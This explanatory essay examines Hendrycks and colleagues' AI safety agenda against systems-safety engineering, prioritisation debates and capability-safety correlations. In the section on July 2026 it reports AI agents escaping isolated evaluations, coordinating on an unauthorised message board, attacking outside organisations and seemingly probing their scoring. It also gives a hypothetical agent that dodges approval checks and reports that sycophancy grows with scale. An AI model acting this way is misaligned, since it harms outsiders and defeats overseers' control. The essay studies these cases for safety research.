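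The change from "external" to "systemic" matters because "external" separates the model from the computers, staff and institutions around it, while "systemic" includes them in what has to be safe. Safety engineers think about safety in this broader way.

The April description of alignment refers to inherent hazards instead of steering, and this has a drawback. "Steering" covers the good that a system should do as well as the harm it should avoid. A chatbot that refuses every request has few inherent hazards, but nobody has steered it towards anything useful. The April wording does make the four areas look more uniform, and it matches the terms Hendrycks used elsewhere that spring. In a post for people concerned about existential risk, he used the same wording for alignment and defined robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards from sources other than the model. The two definitions sort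 hazards by whether they come from inside or outside the model, which is the part of the framework safety engineers find hardest to accept.

### Is a property of a model a hazard?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose work Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on, uses "hazard" differently, to mean a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if conditions in the environment are bad enough. Whether a valve is dangerous, for example, depends on the plant, what flows through the valve and what the operators do when it sticks. By this definition, a hidden backdoor in a model is not yet a hazard. The hazard is that a stranger can open the door to the building, which depends on the guard, the lock and the other checks as well as the model.

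Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) apply similar reasoning to misuse in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. A phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords, can look just like an ordinary business email. The harm may come from the page it links to, which the model writing the email has no access to. Training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore can't solve the problem, and much of the protection has to come from other defences, such as email filters. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) applies lessons from Leveson's field to AI and looks for the causes of harm in organisations and institutions as well as in software. Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that assessors need to specify where and how people will use a system before they can judge its safety.

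Part of this dispute is about words. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "hazard" in a recognised sense, since their definition nearly matches the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees consult when they write safety standards. The more important question is what people overlook when they start from the model.

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent delete duplicate files to save space. The shop keeps its customer records on a main server, with a copy on another server and a nightly backup.

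An analyst who uses the four areas of 2021 begins with what could go wrong with the agent. It might treat free space as the goal and delete files that people need (alignment). Somebody might hide an instruction in a file that tricks the agent into deleting other files (robustness). A detector could stop the agent when it deletes an unusual number of files (monitoring), and better security could keep intruders from taking it over (systemic safety). These sensible concerns each suggest research that would help many companies.

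An analyst using Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with the loss to be prevented, which here is the shop permanently losing its records. She then looks for system states that could lead to that loss, such as having only one copy of the records. Next she diagrams who controls what and what information they get back. The agent deletes files, an administrator can pause the backups, and a manager schedules maintenance. For each action, she asks whether it could be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

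Her questions lead her to the following sequence. On Friday the administrator pauses the backups for maintenance and deletes the old ones to make room. On Saturday the agent, as instructed, deletes the duplicate copy of the records. On Sunday the main server's disk fails. The agent has made no mistake, nobody has attacked it, and the detector has flagged nothing unusual. A simple rule forbidding the agent to delete anything without a recent backup would have prevented the loss.

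The risk equation can describe this sequence afterwards, with the missing backup counted as a vulnerability or a reduced ability to cope. But an analyst who starts from the model has little reason to look at the maintenance calendar.

The systems method can identify a hazard without showing whether a particular agent is likely to cause it. Suppose the agent has learned that it needs approval only for large deletions, and so makes many small ones. The STPA analyst will probably list "agent deletes files without approval", but to find out whether this agent is likely to do that, and whether it would hide it, she needs the kind of research that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. If a thousand companies use the same agent, correcting it once may also be cheaper than correcting a thousand sets of safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less persuasive here than for phishing, because the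 harmful purpose of a phishing email lies with the sender, whereas this agent has the same tendency to avoid approval in every company that uses it.

Analysts have begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) started from a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. He listed control actions that could be unsafe and worked out how some of them might come about. He concluded that the method can uncover causes that less structured analysis may miss, and recommended using it alongside tests of what models can do. The deployment was hypothetical, so the exercise could not show that the method reduces accidents.

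For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed practitioners about their first reactions to two safety engineering methods, STPA and an older one that examines how components fail. The interviews suggested that both could give companies a useful structure for assessing social and ethical risks but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace of work.

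Hendrycks and Mazeika accept much of the engineers' criticism. They call safety an emergent property of a sociotechnical system, meaning that it depends on how people, organisations and machines interact, and they adapted a diagram of such a system from Leveson. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) also warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. The *Conclusion* to the chapter on complex systems rejects the idea that AI safety is a mathematical puzzle that can be solved once and for all.

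The 2021 agenda only partly reflects this. Neither of the two research problems in its section on systemic safety would have saved the shop's records. Hendrycks and colleagues describe that section as incomplete and say they focused on technical research because most of their readers were technical researchers. That is a fair reason to limit a research agenda, but it would be a poor reason for a company to treat the four areas as a complete safety assessment.

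### Could the list miss the decisive problem?

Some researchers who worry about existential risk have the opposite complaint, that the agenda is too broad because one problem matters far more than the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes a lethal challenge with a time limit, because weaker and weaker groups, with a smaller share of the world's computing power, become able over time to build a system that destroys the world. If the most powerful groups all hold back, they only postpone the deadline. Someone who accepts this argument will judge each research problem by whether it helps people control such a system in time, and better recognition of stop signs probably doesn't.

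Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10% from an AI system that nobody can control and 2% from all other hazards, and that these risks don't overlap, so the total is 12%. Halving the risk from all other hazards lowers the total to 11%, while halving the risk from uncontrollable AI lowers it to 7%. A field could therefore make rapid progress on the other hazards and publish many successful papers, yet leave the total risk almost unchanged. If the two figures were reversed, working on those other hazards would be the field's best option.

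Good behaviour in current models doesn't show which figures are more accurate. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public adaptation of a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but still argues that alignment is hard and unsolved.

Hendrycks gave his longest answer to the complaint in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts with Thomas Woodside. The series sets out a research programme with three principles. Safety researchers should use the habits that have served machine learning well, such as breaking a distant goal into small problems and measuring progress on each. They should avoid advancing general capabilities, and they should attend to organisations and incentives as well as models. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that the older, more mathematical approaches had made little progress and could not absorb many new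 researchers, but they presented their programme as a supplement to those approaches.

They defend a broad agenda by comparing it to an investment portfolio, because a field that pursues only its favourite idea fails if that idea fails. They add that safety depends on several factors multiplied together, so a perfect technical solution achieves little if it is too expensive for anyone to use.

The comparison with finance is weaker than it looks. Investors spread their money because they will give up some profit to avoid large swings in their wealth. People trying to prevent a catastrophe want to reduce its probability as much as possible, and have no separate reason to prefer a steady return. If alignment research helps only once it is complete, spreading researchers thinly could be the worst choice. The better argument for working on many problems is that the tenth researcher on a neglected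 problem will probably achieve more than the thousandth on a popular one, and that early work shows which problems are worth more effort.

Hendrycks had some evidence that nobody knew which problem was decisive. When he collected comments on the 2021 paper, well-informed researchers often gave opposite advice, with some considering certain alignment problems unimportant and others considering the same problems the most critical. The paper therefore included most lines of research. This was reasonable given the disagreement, but such a broad list gives little guidance on which problem to choose.

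The agenda also includes hard problems. An appendix rates each problem for importance, neglect and tractability (how much progress researchers can expect). Value clarification and unintended consequences get the lowest tractability rating, so even a large effort on them might achieve little for now. However, Hendrycks says in the 2022 post that he selected problems suited to machine learning experiments, and that the list does not cover all of AI safety.

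Comparing the paper with that post suggests that the choice of audience affected the content. In the 2021 paper, power-seeking appears in the section on unintended consequences, as one example of a goal that might emerge by accident. In the post, it is the first topic under alignment. Hendrycks gives it the highest rating for importance and estimates that only a handful of people work on it. He also reports the objections that armies may not want systems that avoid power and that the tendency to seek it may be impossible to overcome. Both would have been awkward in a paper meant to attract newcomers. Part of the difference may reflect another year of thought. Still, a newcomer who read only the paper would not have learned how important one of its authors considered the problem.

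### Did tact mislead the readers?

Hendrycks explained in the same post that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of existential risk. A reader could fairly object that authors who ask a field to change its priorities should give their main reason.

Much can be said in the paper's defence. Its stated reasons are real; cars do misread signs, for example. It mentions systems that deceive their monitors, and its appendix gives the highest importance rating to problems whose solution would reduce the risk of "more plausible permanent catastrophes", so a careful reader could work out what worried the authors. People who want to deceive an audience don't usually explain themselves under their own names, as Hendrycks did, or put existential risk in the title of a paper, as he and Mazeika did in 2022.

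But telling readers the motive is more useful than leaving them to discover it, because the motive affects which experiments are worth doing. A researcher who wants an anomaly detector for self-driving cars will test it on fog, glare and pedestrians in costumes. If the purpose is to catch an AI system that hides its intentions, she should test the detector on something that is trying to evade it. If she has only the first purpose in mind, she could spend years on a detector that doesn't help with the second.

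Hendrycks and Woodside warned that a field could drift when its members do not share its original aim, and concluded that researchers and funders who care about existential risk would have to keep the work relevant to it. This is a difficulty for the whole strategy, because the more newcomers the paper attracts for other reasons, the more a small group has to guide them towards a purpose that the paper only hints at.

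## Why put safety first now, and is it too early?

The introduction to the 2021 paper contains an argument for urgency that a researcher can accept without believing in existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Developers make most of the decisions that determine a system's safety early on, and later find them hard to reverse.
2. Safety methods need years of scrutiny before anyone can rely on them.
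3. The methods that engineers use for hardware and ordinary software don't carry over to systems that learn.
4. Competition pushes companies to cut corners, and regulators usually act only after a catastrophe.
5. Researchers should therefore start working on safety now.

This argument about timing doesn't show that safety should be a leading priority, because a field could start work on all twelve problems today with one in fifty of its researchers.

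### The 75% figure

Hendrycks and colleagues write that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions occur early in development. They credit *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a 1984 report by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller for the US Department of Defense, and also cite Nancy Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In the textbook, Leveson attributes a range of 70 to 80% to the same report, so 75% may be the midpoint. Fleming and Leveson's *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (2015) gives the same range in the text and 80% in a diagram. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives a wider range for a similar claim.

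| Where the figure appears | Share | Which decisions | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 75% | The most critical for safety | Early in development |
| *Engineering a Safer World* | 70–80% | The most critical for safety | Early concept development |
| Fleming and Leveson | 70–80% | All that affect safety | Early concept development |
| NASA | 70–90% | Design decisions that affect safety | Up to and including architectural design |

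The rows don't describe the same quantity. The most critical decisions are only some of those that affect safety, and architectural design comes well after the first concept. Leveson writes that Frola and Miller "claim" the figure, while she and Fleming call it an estimate from the defence community. They don't explain how anyone counted the decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since choosing an engine might count as one decision or two hundred. Miller knew the subject well but was not neutral, because he was one of the founders of system safety, the discipline whose members wanted a say in early design.

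The number is best read as a rule of thumb from experienced engineers. Leveson's account of what goes wrong when projects address safety late is more persuasive. Safety analysts study a design while the designers make decisions without them. By the time the analysts finish, a major change would cost too much, so the designers defend what they have. If they lose the argument, they add a patch or a spare component. Leveson argues that designers who had the same information at the start could build something safer for no more money, because they would redo less work and pay for fewer unnecessary protections.

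Even if we accurately measured the percentage of safety decisions made early, we would not know how much harm early work prevents. Suppose a company makes 100 safety decisions about an AI system, 75 of them before training begins. One of the last 25, whether to connect the system to the Internet, could matter more than all 75 early ones.

### Does the figure apply to models that companies retrain?

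An aircraft type can stay in production for decades with the same basic airframe, whereas AI companies replace their models within months or a few years. Each new model is a chance to correct earlier mistakes, which seems to weaken the case for starting safety work early.

How much retraining weakens the case for early safety work depends on whether the mistake is in the model or in the systems built around it. Suppose a company gives its first AI agent full access to customers' email because that is the easiest way to make the agent work, and other companies build products that rely on this access. Three generations later, retraining has made the model much better at ignoring malicious instructions, but the company still can't narrow the access without breaking those products.

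Some choices about the models themselves have lasted too. Developers still train large language models on enormous collections of text that no one has read in full. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* calls the lasting influence of early work "founder effects".

Suppose again, using invented numbers, that 75 of 100 decisions come early. If each new generation reopens 60 of them, a safety effort that starts one generation late has missed the chance to influence 15. If each generation reopens only 10, the effort has missed 65. The case for urgency is much stronger in the second situation, but we can't tell from a 1984 report on aircraft which situation AI developers are in.

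Retraining also creates a danger. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book, Leveson warns that safe designs frequently become unsafe and lead to accidents because someone changes the system or its surroundings in a way that violates the assumptions of the original analysis. A company that replaces its model every few months keeps making such changes. This would be a reason to work on safety continuously even if early decisions had no special importance.

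If most of the important decisions come early, and the early period of deep learning is over, starting to prioritize safety in 2026 achieves less than it would have in 2021. The best reply to this objection is that new kinds of system have their own early periods. Companies are still deciding what permissions to give agents that work unsupervised for hours, and those decisions may be hard to reverse in five years.

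### The Internet and the test of time

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Internet to illustrate the harm of delaying safety work. Its designers built it as an academic tool without safety or security in mind, and after decades of patches its protection is complicated and still incomplete. For example, the original email protocol let senders claim any address. Engineers later added ways to check the sender, but these help only when both the sender's and the recipient's providers use them, so forged messages still get through.

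This is good evidence that adding security late is expensive, but weaker evidence that earlier research would have avoided the expense. When the Internet's basic protocols took shape in the 1970s, computers were slow and researchers were only beginning to publish the kind of cryptography that now protects online payments. Strict security requirements might have delayed the network or led people to choose a simpler rival. A good deal of security can also be added later. Most web traffic is encrypted today, although the web's inventor did not build encryption into it.

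The argument that safety methods need time rests on an example from mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Experts accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw. Nobody had a correct proof until 1976. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that safety solutions have to be "age tested" as well as reviewed by experts.

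But Heawood found Kempe's mistake by looking carefully, which he might have done in 1880. Machine learning has an example that is stronger evidence that finding mistakes takes scrutiny rather than years. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against tampered images that a leading conference had just accepted. Within weeks, before the conference took place, they completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh, showing that peer review had failed.

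Some flaws do take years to appear, because the conditions that reveal them don't exist yet. A monitor that catches every trick of a 2021 model may miss those of a much more capable one, and no amount of effort in 2021 could have tested that. Finding such flaws requires waiting for better models. This doesn't support the argument for starting safety work early, because people who think the work is premature also say researchers should wait for better models.

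### Do the older methods fail?

The methods that engineers developed for machinery mostly look for parts that break, and software had already caused trouble for them. Fleming and Leveson give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which failed without any part having to break. Its software wrongly registered the spacecraft as being on the ground and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

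Hendrycks and colleagues consider learned models even harder to manage than conventional programs. Programmers divide a conventional program into modules, which they can check and repair one at a time without disturbing the rest. A learned model has no such divisions. Developers test it on particular cases, so they learn little about how it handles others, and they can't remove its errors with a short patch.

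This is probably the strongest part of the 2021 argument, though it applies only to the inside of the model. A company whose agent has unnecessary permissions can follow existing advice and needs no new research.

### Competition, regulation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that researchers can't rely on companies and governments to make AI safe, and they use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with competitors and pressured inspectors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

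Boeing designed the original 737 in the 1960s to sit low to the ground. The MAX's larger engines did not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. The early decision therefore constrained designers half a century later, but nobody in the 1960s could have been expected to foresee the problem, and more safety research then would hardly have prevented it.

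Boeing also had the knowledge to prevent the crashes, since aerospace engineers have long known not to let one faulty sensor control something so dangerous. The case is good evidence that competition can undermine safety even in a heavily regulated industry, but the obvious remedies are independent inspectors and managers who listen to engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues connect competition to research by arguing that research can make safety cheaper, so that companies have less to gain from neglecting it, and can give regulators ready-made solutions to require. That is plausible for AI, where many solutions don't exist yet, but more research would not have helped much at Boeing.

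They also overstate how late regulators are when they write that robust safety regulation is "almost always developed only after a catastrophe". The United States required licences for commercial nuclear reactors from 1954, three years before its first full-scale nuclear power station opened. In 1976, after biologists had warned of the risks, it issued safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, without waiting for a disaster. Governments can act early when scientists warn them clearly, which if anything helps the case for having safety researchers.

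A defender of markets would point out that the 737 MAX was also a commercial disaster. Authorities grounded the plane, for about 20 months in the United States, and Boeing lost many billions of dollars. Companies know such failures are expensive. Customers also reward reliability in everyday products, and a coding assistant that regularly deletes files will soon lose its subscribers.

Commercial pressure works for failures that customers notice. Suppose two products each handle 1,000 tasks a year per customer. One causes a disaster once in a million tasks and the other once in ten million. Each year, about one customer in 1,000 sees a disaster with the worse product and one in 10,000 with the better one, so almost nobody can tell from experience which is safer. Insurers and large buyers can pool information, but this helps only after enough disasters have happened to compare the products.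 Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but think these incentives don't extend to rare events beyond past experience. Customers also have less reason to pay for the protection of outsiders.

Aviation is the best example of an industry that became safe by learning from its accidents. According to the National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process*, airlines, manufacturers and the US regulator developed the present safety process over the industry's whole history. Fleming and Leveson likewise count experience among the reasons for aviation's remarkable safety.

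But they list three others: the industry adopted new technology cautiously, introduced automation carefully to support people, and kept the parts of the system largely separate, so that one failure did not easily spread. AI companies share few of these habits. An airline may spend years introducing a new aircraft, whereas an AI company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, and all of them get the same flaws at once.

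Learning from accidents also became less productive. The National Academies report found that the accident rate per departure had improved only slightly in 20 years, while air travel grew by about 5% a year, a pace that multiplies travel by more than 2.6 in two decades. If departures grow that fast and the accident rate stays the same, the number of accidents grows just as fast. People can learn from an accident only if enough of them survive it, so the aviation model offers little reassurance about existential risks.

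### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version of the objection that safety research is premature comes from Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and was chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu when he made it in 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People have not landed on Mars yet, and it would be odd to ask today's engineers to plan for crowded cities there when they know nothing about how people will live in them and have plenty of problems on Earth.

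Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more precise argument in May 2024. A departing head of safety research at OpenAI had written that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that nobody yet had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the demand to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that engineers could hardly have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented, and that safety came later, through years of gradual improvement along with the technology.

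Ng and LeCun have continued to argue along these lines. In 2024 Ng opposed a Californian bill on advanced AI models, arguing that safety is a property of applications. His example was an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, so its manufacturer can't make it safe for every use in advance. LeCun still believes that the decisive invention has yet to be made. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

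Safety engineers give them some support. Leveson complains that her profession wastes money by applying old techniques to systems they do not fit. Researchers who invent techniques for a machine that nobody has designed seem even more likely to make this mistake. Fleming and Leveson found the same problem with conventional hazard analysis at the concept stage. One such analysis of a planned air traffic system listed "human error" and "design flaw, coding error, software OS problem" as possible causes of accidents. These causes apply to almost any system, so listing them does not help anyone design a better one.

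Perhaps the most difficult objection follows from the 2021 paper itself. If methods developed for one technology fail on the next, then methods for the image classifiers and language models of 2021 may not work on whatever comes after them. A critic who agrees with LeCun about language models can accept the complaint about older methods and use it as a reason to wait.

### Replies to the objection

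Ng's comparison applies only to distant dangers. The 2021 agenda includes misread stop signs, backdoors and overconfident models, which were already problems when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote it. But they were also thinking of existential risk, and Ng could fairly ask them to defend that concern too.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley offered a different version of the comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that companies and governments are spending heavily to build machines with human-level intelligence, and he likened this to preparing to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Engineers on such a project would have good reason to think about air before the first launch.

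The two versions also differ in how much warning people would get. A Martian population would grow slowly and be easy to count, so the colonists would have decades between noticing the trend and running out of room. AI researchers, by contrast, have repeatedly failed to predict what the next model would be able to do.

The amount of warning researchers need depends on how long their work takes. Suppose a solution needs ten years of research and five of testing. Researchers can wait 15 years to begin if the dangerous system is 30 years away, but they are already three years late if it is 12 years away. LeCun may be right that human-level AI needs further inventions, but his argument supports waiting only if he also knows that those inventions won't arrive soon. Someone who thinks both dates are possible should start before knowing which is right, at least on research that would take a long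 time.

LeCun's jet airliner example only partly supports his view. In 1925 nobody could have designed safety features for a jet airliner, but people were already doing work that would later make jets safer. American government researchers were testing wings in wind tunnels, and in 1926 Congress passed a law that led to pilot licences and aircraft inspections. The history of the first jet airliner, the British Comet, supports both sides. Two Comets broke apart in the air in 1954 because repeated changes in cabin pressure had weakened the metal. Engineers learned a great deal from the wreckage, as LeCun would expect, but they could interpret it because others had been studying metal fatigue for about a century.

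Fleming and Leveson show that careful analysis can be useful before a system is built. They studied an American plan for aircraft to follow computer-calculated paths, fixed in space and time, from one airport gate to another. The plan existed mainly as a general description, from which they worked out who would control what. They then looked for gaps and conflicts in these responsibilities and derived specific requirements. For example, if a controller gets one alert that an aircraft has left its path and another that two aircraft are too close together, the display should make the second more prominent. They report that their method finds many more kinds of problem than conventional early analysis, though they invented the method and made the comparison themselves.

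The example only partly answers LeCun. The planners knew what aircraft, pilots and controllers were like, while nobody knows the basic design of a machine much smarter than people. Still, some protections don't require much knowledge of the design. *Beyond Normal Accidents* gives the example of electrical connectors with different shapes, which make some wiring mistakes impossible. Engineers can prevent whole classes of accident this way without foreseeing each one.

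Hendrycks and Mazeika disagree with people who say that researchers need more capable systems before they can study long-term safety. They argue that there are already enough neglected problems to work on, and that the rest of the field will produce more capable systems anyway. They compare early safety work to saving for retirement, which people do without knowing what their old age will be like. They also expect governments to choose from whatever ideas are available when a crisis comes, so early work would give leaders something to use. They suggest that anomaly detection might by then be simple and reliable enough to write into regulation.

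These replies best justify early research on measures that work on many AI designs, such as limits on access, and on problems that researchers can already observe. They only weakly justify detailed plans to control a particular kind of superintelligence that may never exist.

### The agents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attacker was probably a large group of its own AI agents and moved to contain them. OpenAI described the incident in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

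The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation would score them, not stealing the answers.

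On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models, two named and one internal, had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The evaluations dated back to April. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

These incidents make it very hard to argue that the systems that would justify safety research do not exist. The agents damaged the security of organisations that had no part in the tests. AI agents that can hack now meet LeCun's condition that a technology should exist before people try to make it safe. It makes no difference whether they are also on the path to human-level intelligence, since Hugging Face had to deal with the attack either way.

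They also resemble two hazards that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about in 2021, when both were largely hypothetical: automated cyberattacks and systems that exploit the metric used to judge them. If METR's interpretation is correct, the agents' interest in the scoring looks like an early stage of the second problem. Hendrycks and colleagues also called for better monitoring. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week after it ended, and only after the victim had made it public, which suggests that the company's monitoring was not good enough for the agents it was running. So at least part of the 2021 agenda applies to technology that did not yet exist, even though Hendrycks and colleagues doubted whether methods would carry over.

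Ng's argument about applications is weaker now than it was in 2024. These agents caused harm during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing, before they had been put to any application, so the harm did not come from a customer's misuse. Market discipline was also of limited use, because the victims were outsiders who could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer supplier.

The objection remains strongest when applied to superintelligence. METR's account does not depend on agents wanting to take over the world or being impossible to control, and OpenAI did stop the agents. They ignored the limits of a test on a large scale, which gives someone who considered uncontrollable AI a remote prospect in June 2026 reason to be less confident. But that person can still reasonably believe that uncontrollable AI would require inventions nobody has made.

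The case for learning from use also survives, and the incidents give it some support. The companies investigated and published what had happened, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. Aviation became safer through investigations of this kind. The comparison is weak, however, because the agents escaped from tests, which are supposed to reveal dangers before anyone else is exposed to them. Developers can learn a lot from repeated escapes, but the outsiders put at risk have not agreed to take part.

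It is less clear that more research since 2021 would have prevented the breaches. Anthropic attributed its own to misconfigured evaluations, and keeping a dangerous program away from other people's computers is an old problem in computer security. Better access controls might have stopped the agents even though nobody understood why they acted as they did. But OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents still found a way to cooperate, so developers can't rely on isolation alone. They also need to know why hundreds of agents joined an attack on an outside company during a test, and whether the next model will do the same. Those questions are about the model's internal workings, where older engineering methods help least.

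## Do more capable models become safer by themselves?

Someone can accept that AI agents already do damage and still doubt that preventing it needs separate research. If most damage comes from incompetence, ordinary progress will reduce it. A model that misreads a scan, invents a court case or deletes the wrong folder has failed at its task, and researchers who make models better at such tasks also make them safer, even if they don't call their work safety research.

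A similar argument applies to instructions. In the 2016 example, a cleaning robot breaks a vase because its designers left vases out of its objective. Today's language models can tell that people want their vases intact without a rule about vases. As models get better at understanding what people mean, a badly worded request should do less harm. If so, the field could fund capabilities research and get safety at no extra cost, while some of the money for separate safety research would go to faults that the next generation of models won't have.

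This describes many everyday failures correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of the model, reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had complained of factual errors.

### Skills that serve harmful ends

A model can understand what people want without acting on it, just as a swindler can understand what his victims want and still cheat them. A more capable model can also be more useful to criminals, better at hiding its own mistakes and better at finding ways to score well without doing the work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with the older GPT-2. GPT-5 is more coherent and knows more, but people may judge it less safe because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

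In a more recent example from computer security, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences. It connected each model to the network without a login and gave it the sole objective of gaining administrative control of the research computers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

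AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff responded to the attacks, and a misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI intended. The models might therefore fail against a real company with good defenders. But the comparison with Sol still shows how quickly the ability to attack has grown, and the two models attacked with the same skills that make them useful to engineers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* accordingly includes plans for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

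### How *Safetywashing* compared safety with capability

Examples can't settle how often safety and capability improve together. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure it. Their title is their name for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks, who had called for separate safety research in 2021, contributed the idea for the study. They proceeded as follows:

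1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. This gave them a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores did not dominate the result.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum was each model's capabilities score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, for example, and a large Mixtral model scored 4.85.
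4. They tested the same models on a safety benchmark, reversed its scale where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

The rank correlation used here, Spearman's, compares the order of the models and ignores the distances between their scores. In an invented example with five models, the most capable model gets rank 5 for capability and the safest gets rank 5 for safety.

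| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. For n models without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way. In the example, a more capable model is nearly always safer.

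Ren and colleagues judged whether a correlation was high by comparing it with the average correlation among the capability benchmarks, about 0.68. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability about that strongly measures little beyond capability. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, which they report as percentages.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
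|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
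| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion to please him | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse.)

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis using the amount of computing power used in training, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 models. A developer could therefore raise its scores on the benchmarks that track capability by training a bigger model, then advertise the gain as safety work.

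But the same result supports the capabilities-oriented view for those benchmarks. If larger models avoid misconceptions anyway, researchers have less reason to work on that problem. Ren and colleagues accept this and advise safety researchers to choose problems that will remain or get worse as models grow. They disagree with that view about the other half of the benchmarks, where extra capability brought little improvement or went along with worse behaviour.

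ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrong behaviour, and larger models can. Sycophancy measures whether a model gives the answer a user wants to hear, and larger models did so more. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing between a model's knowledge and its tendencies, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each new benchmark.

The strongest negative correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. WMDP rates a model as safer the less it knows about subjects such as hacking and dangerous germs, so a more knowledgeable model almost has to score worse. Ren and colleagues themselves call the negative correlation obvious. WMDP scores reflect what a criminal could get out of a model without safeguards, not whether the model would agree to help.

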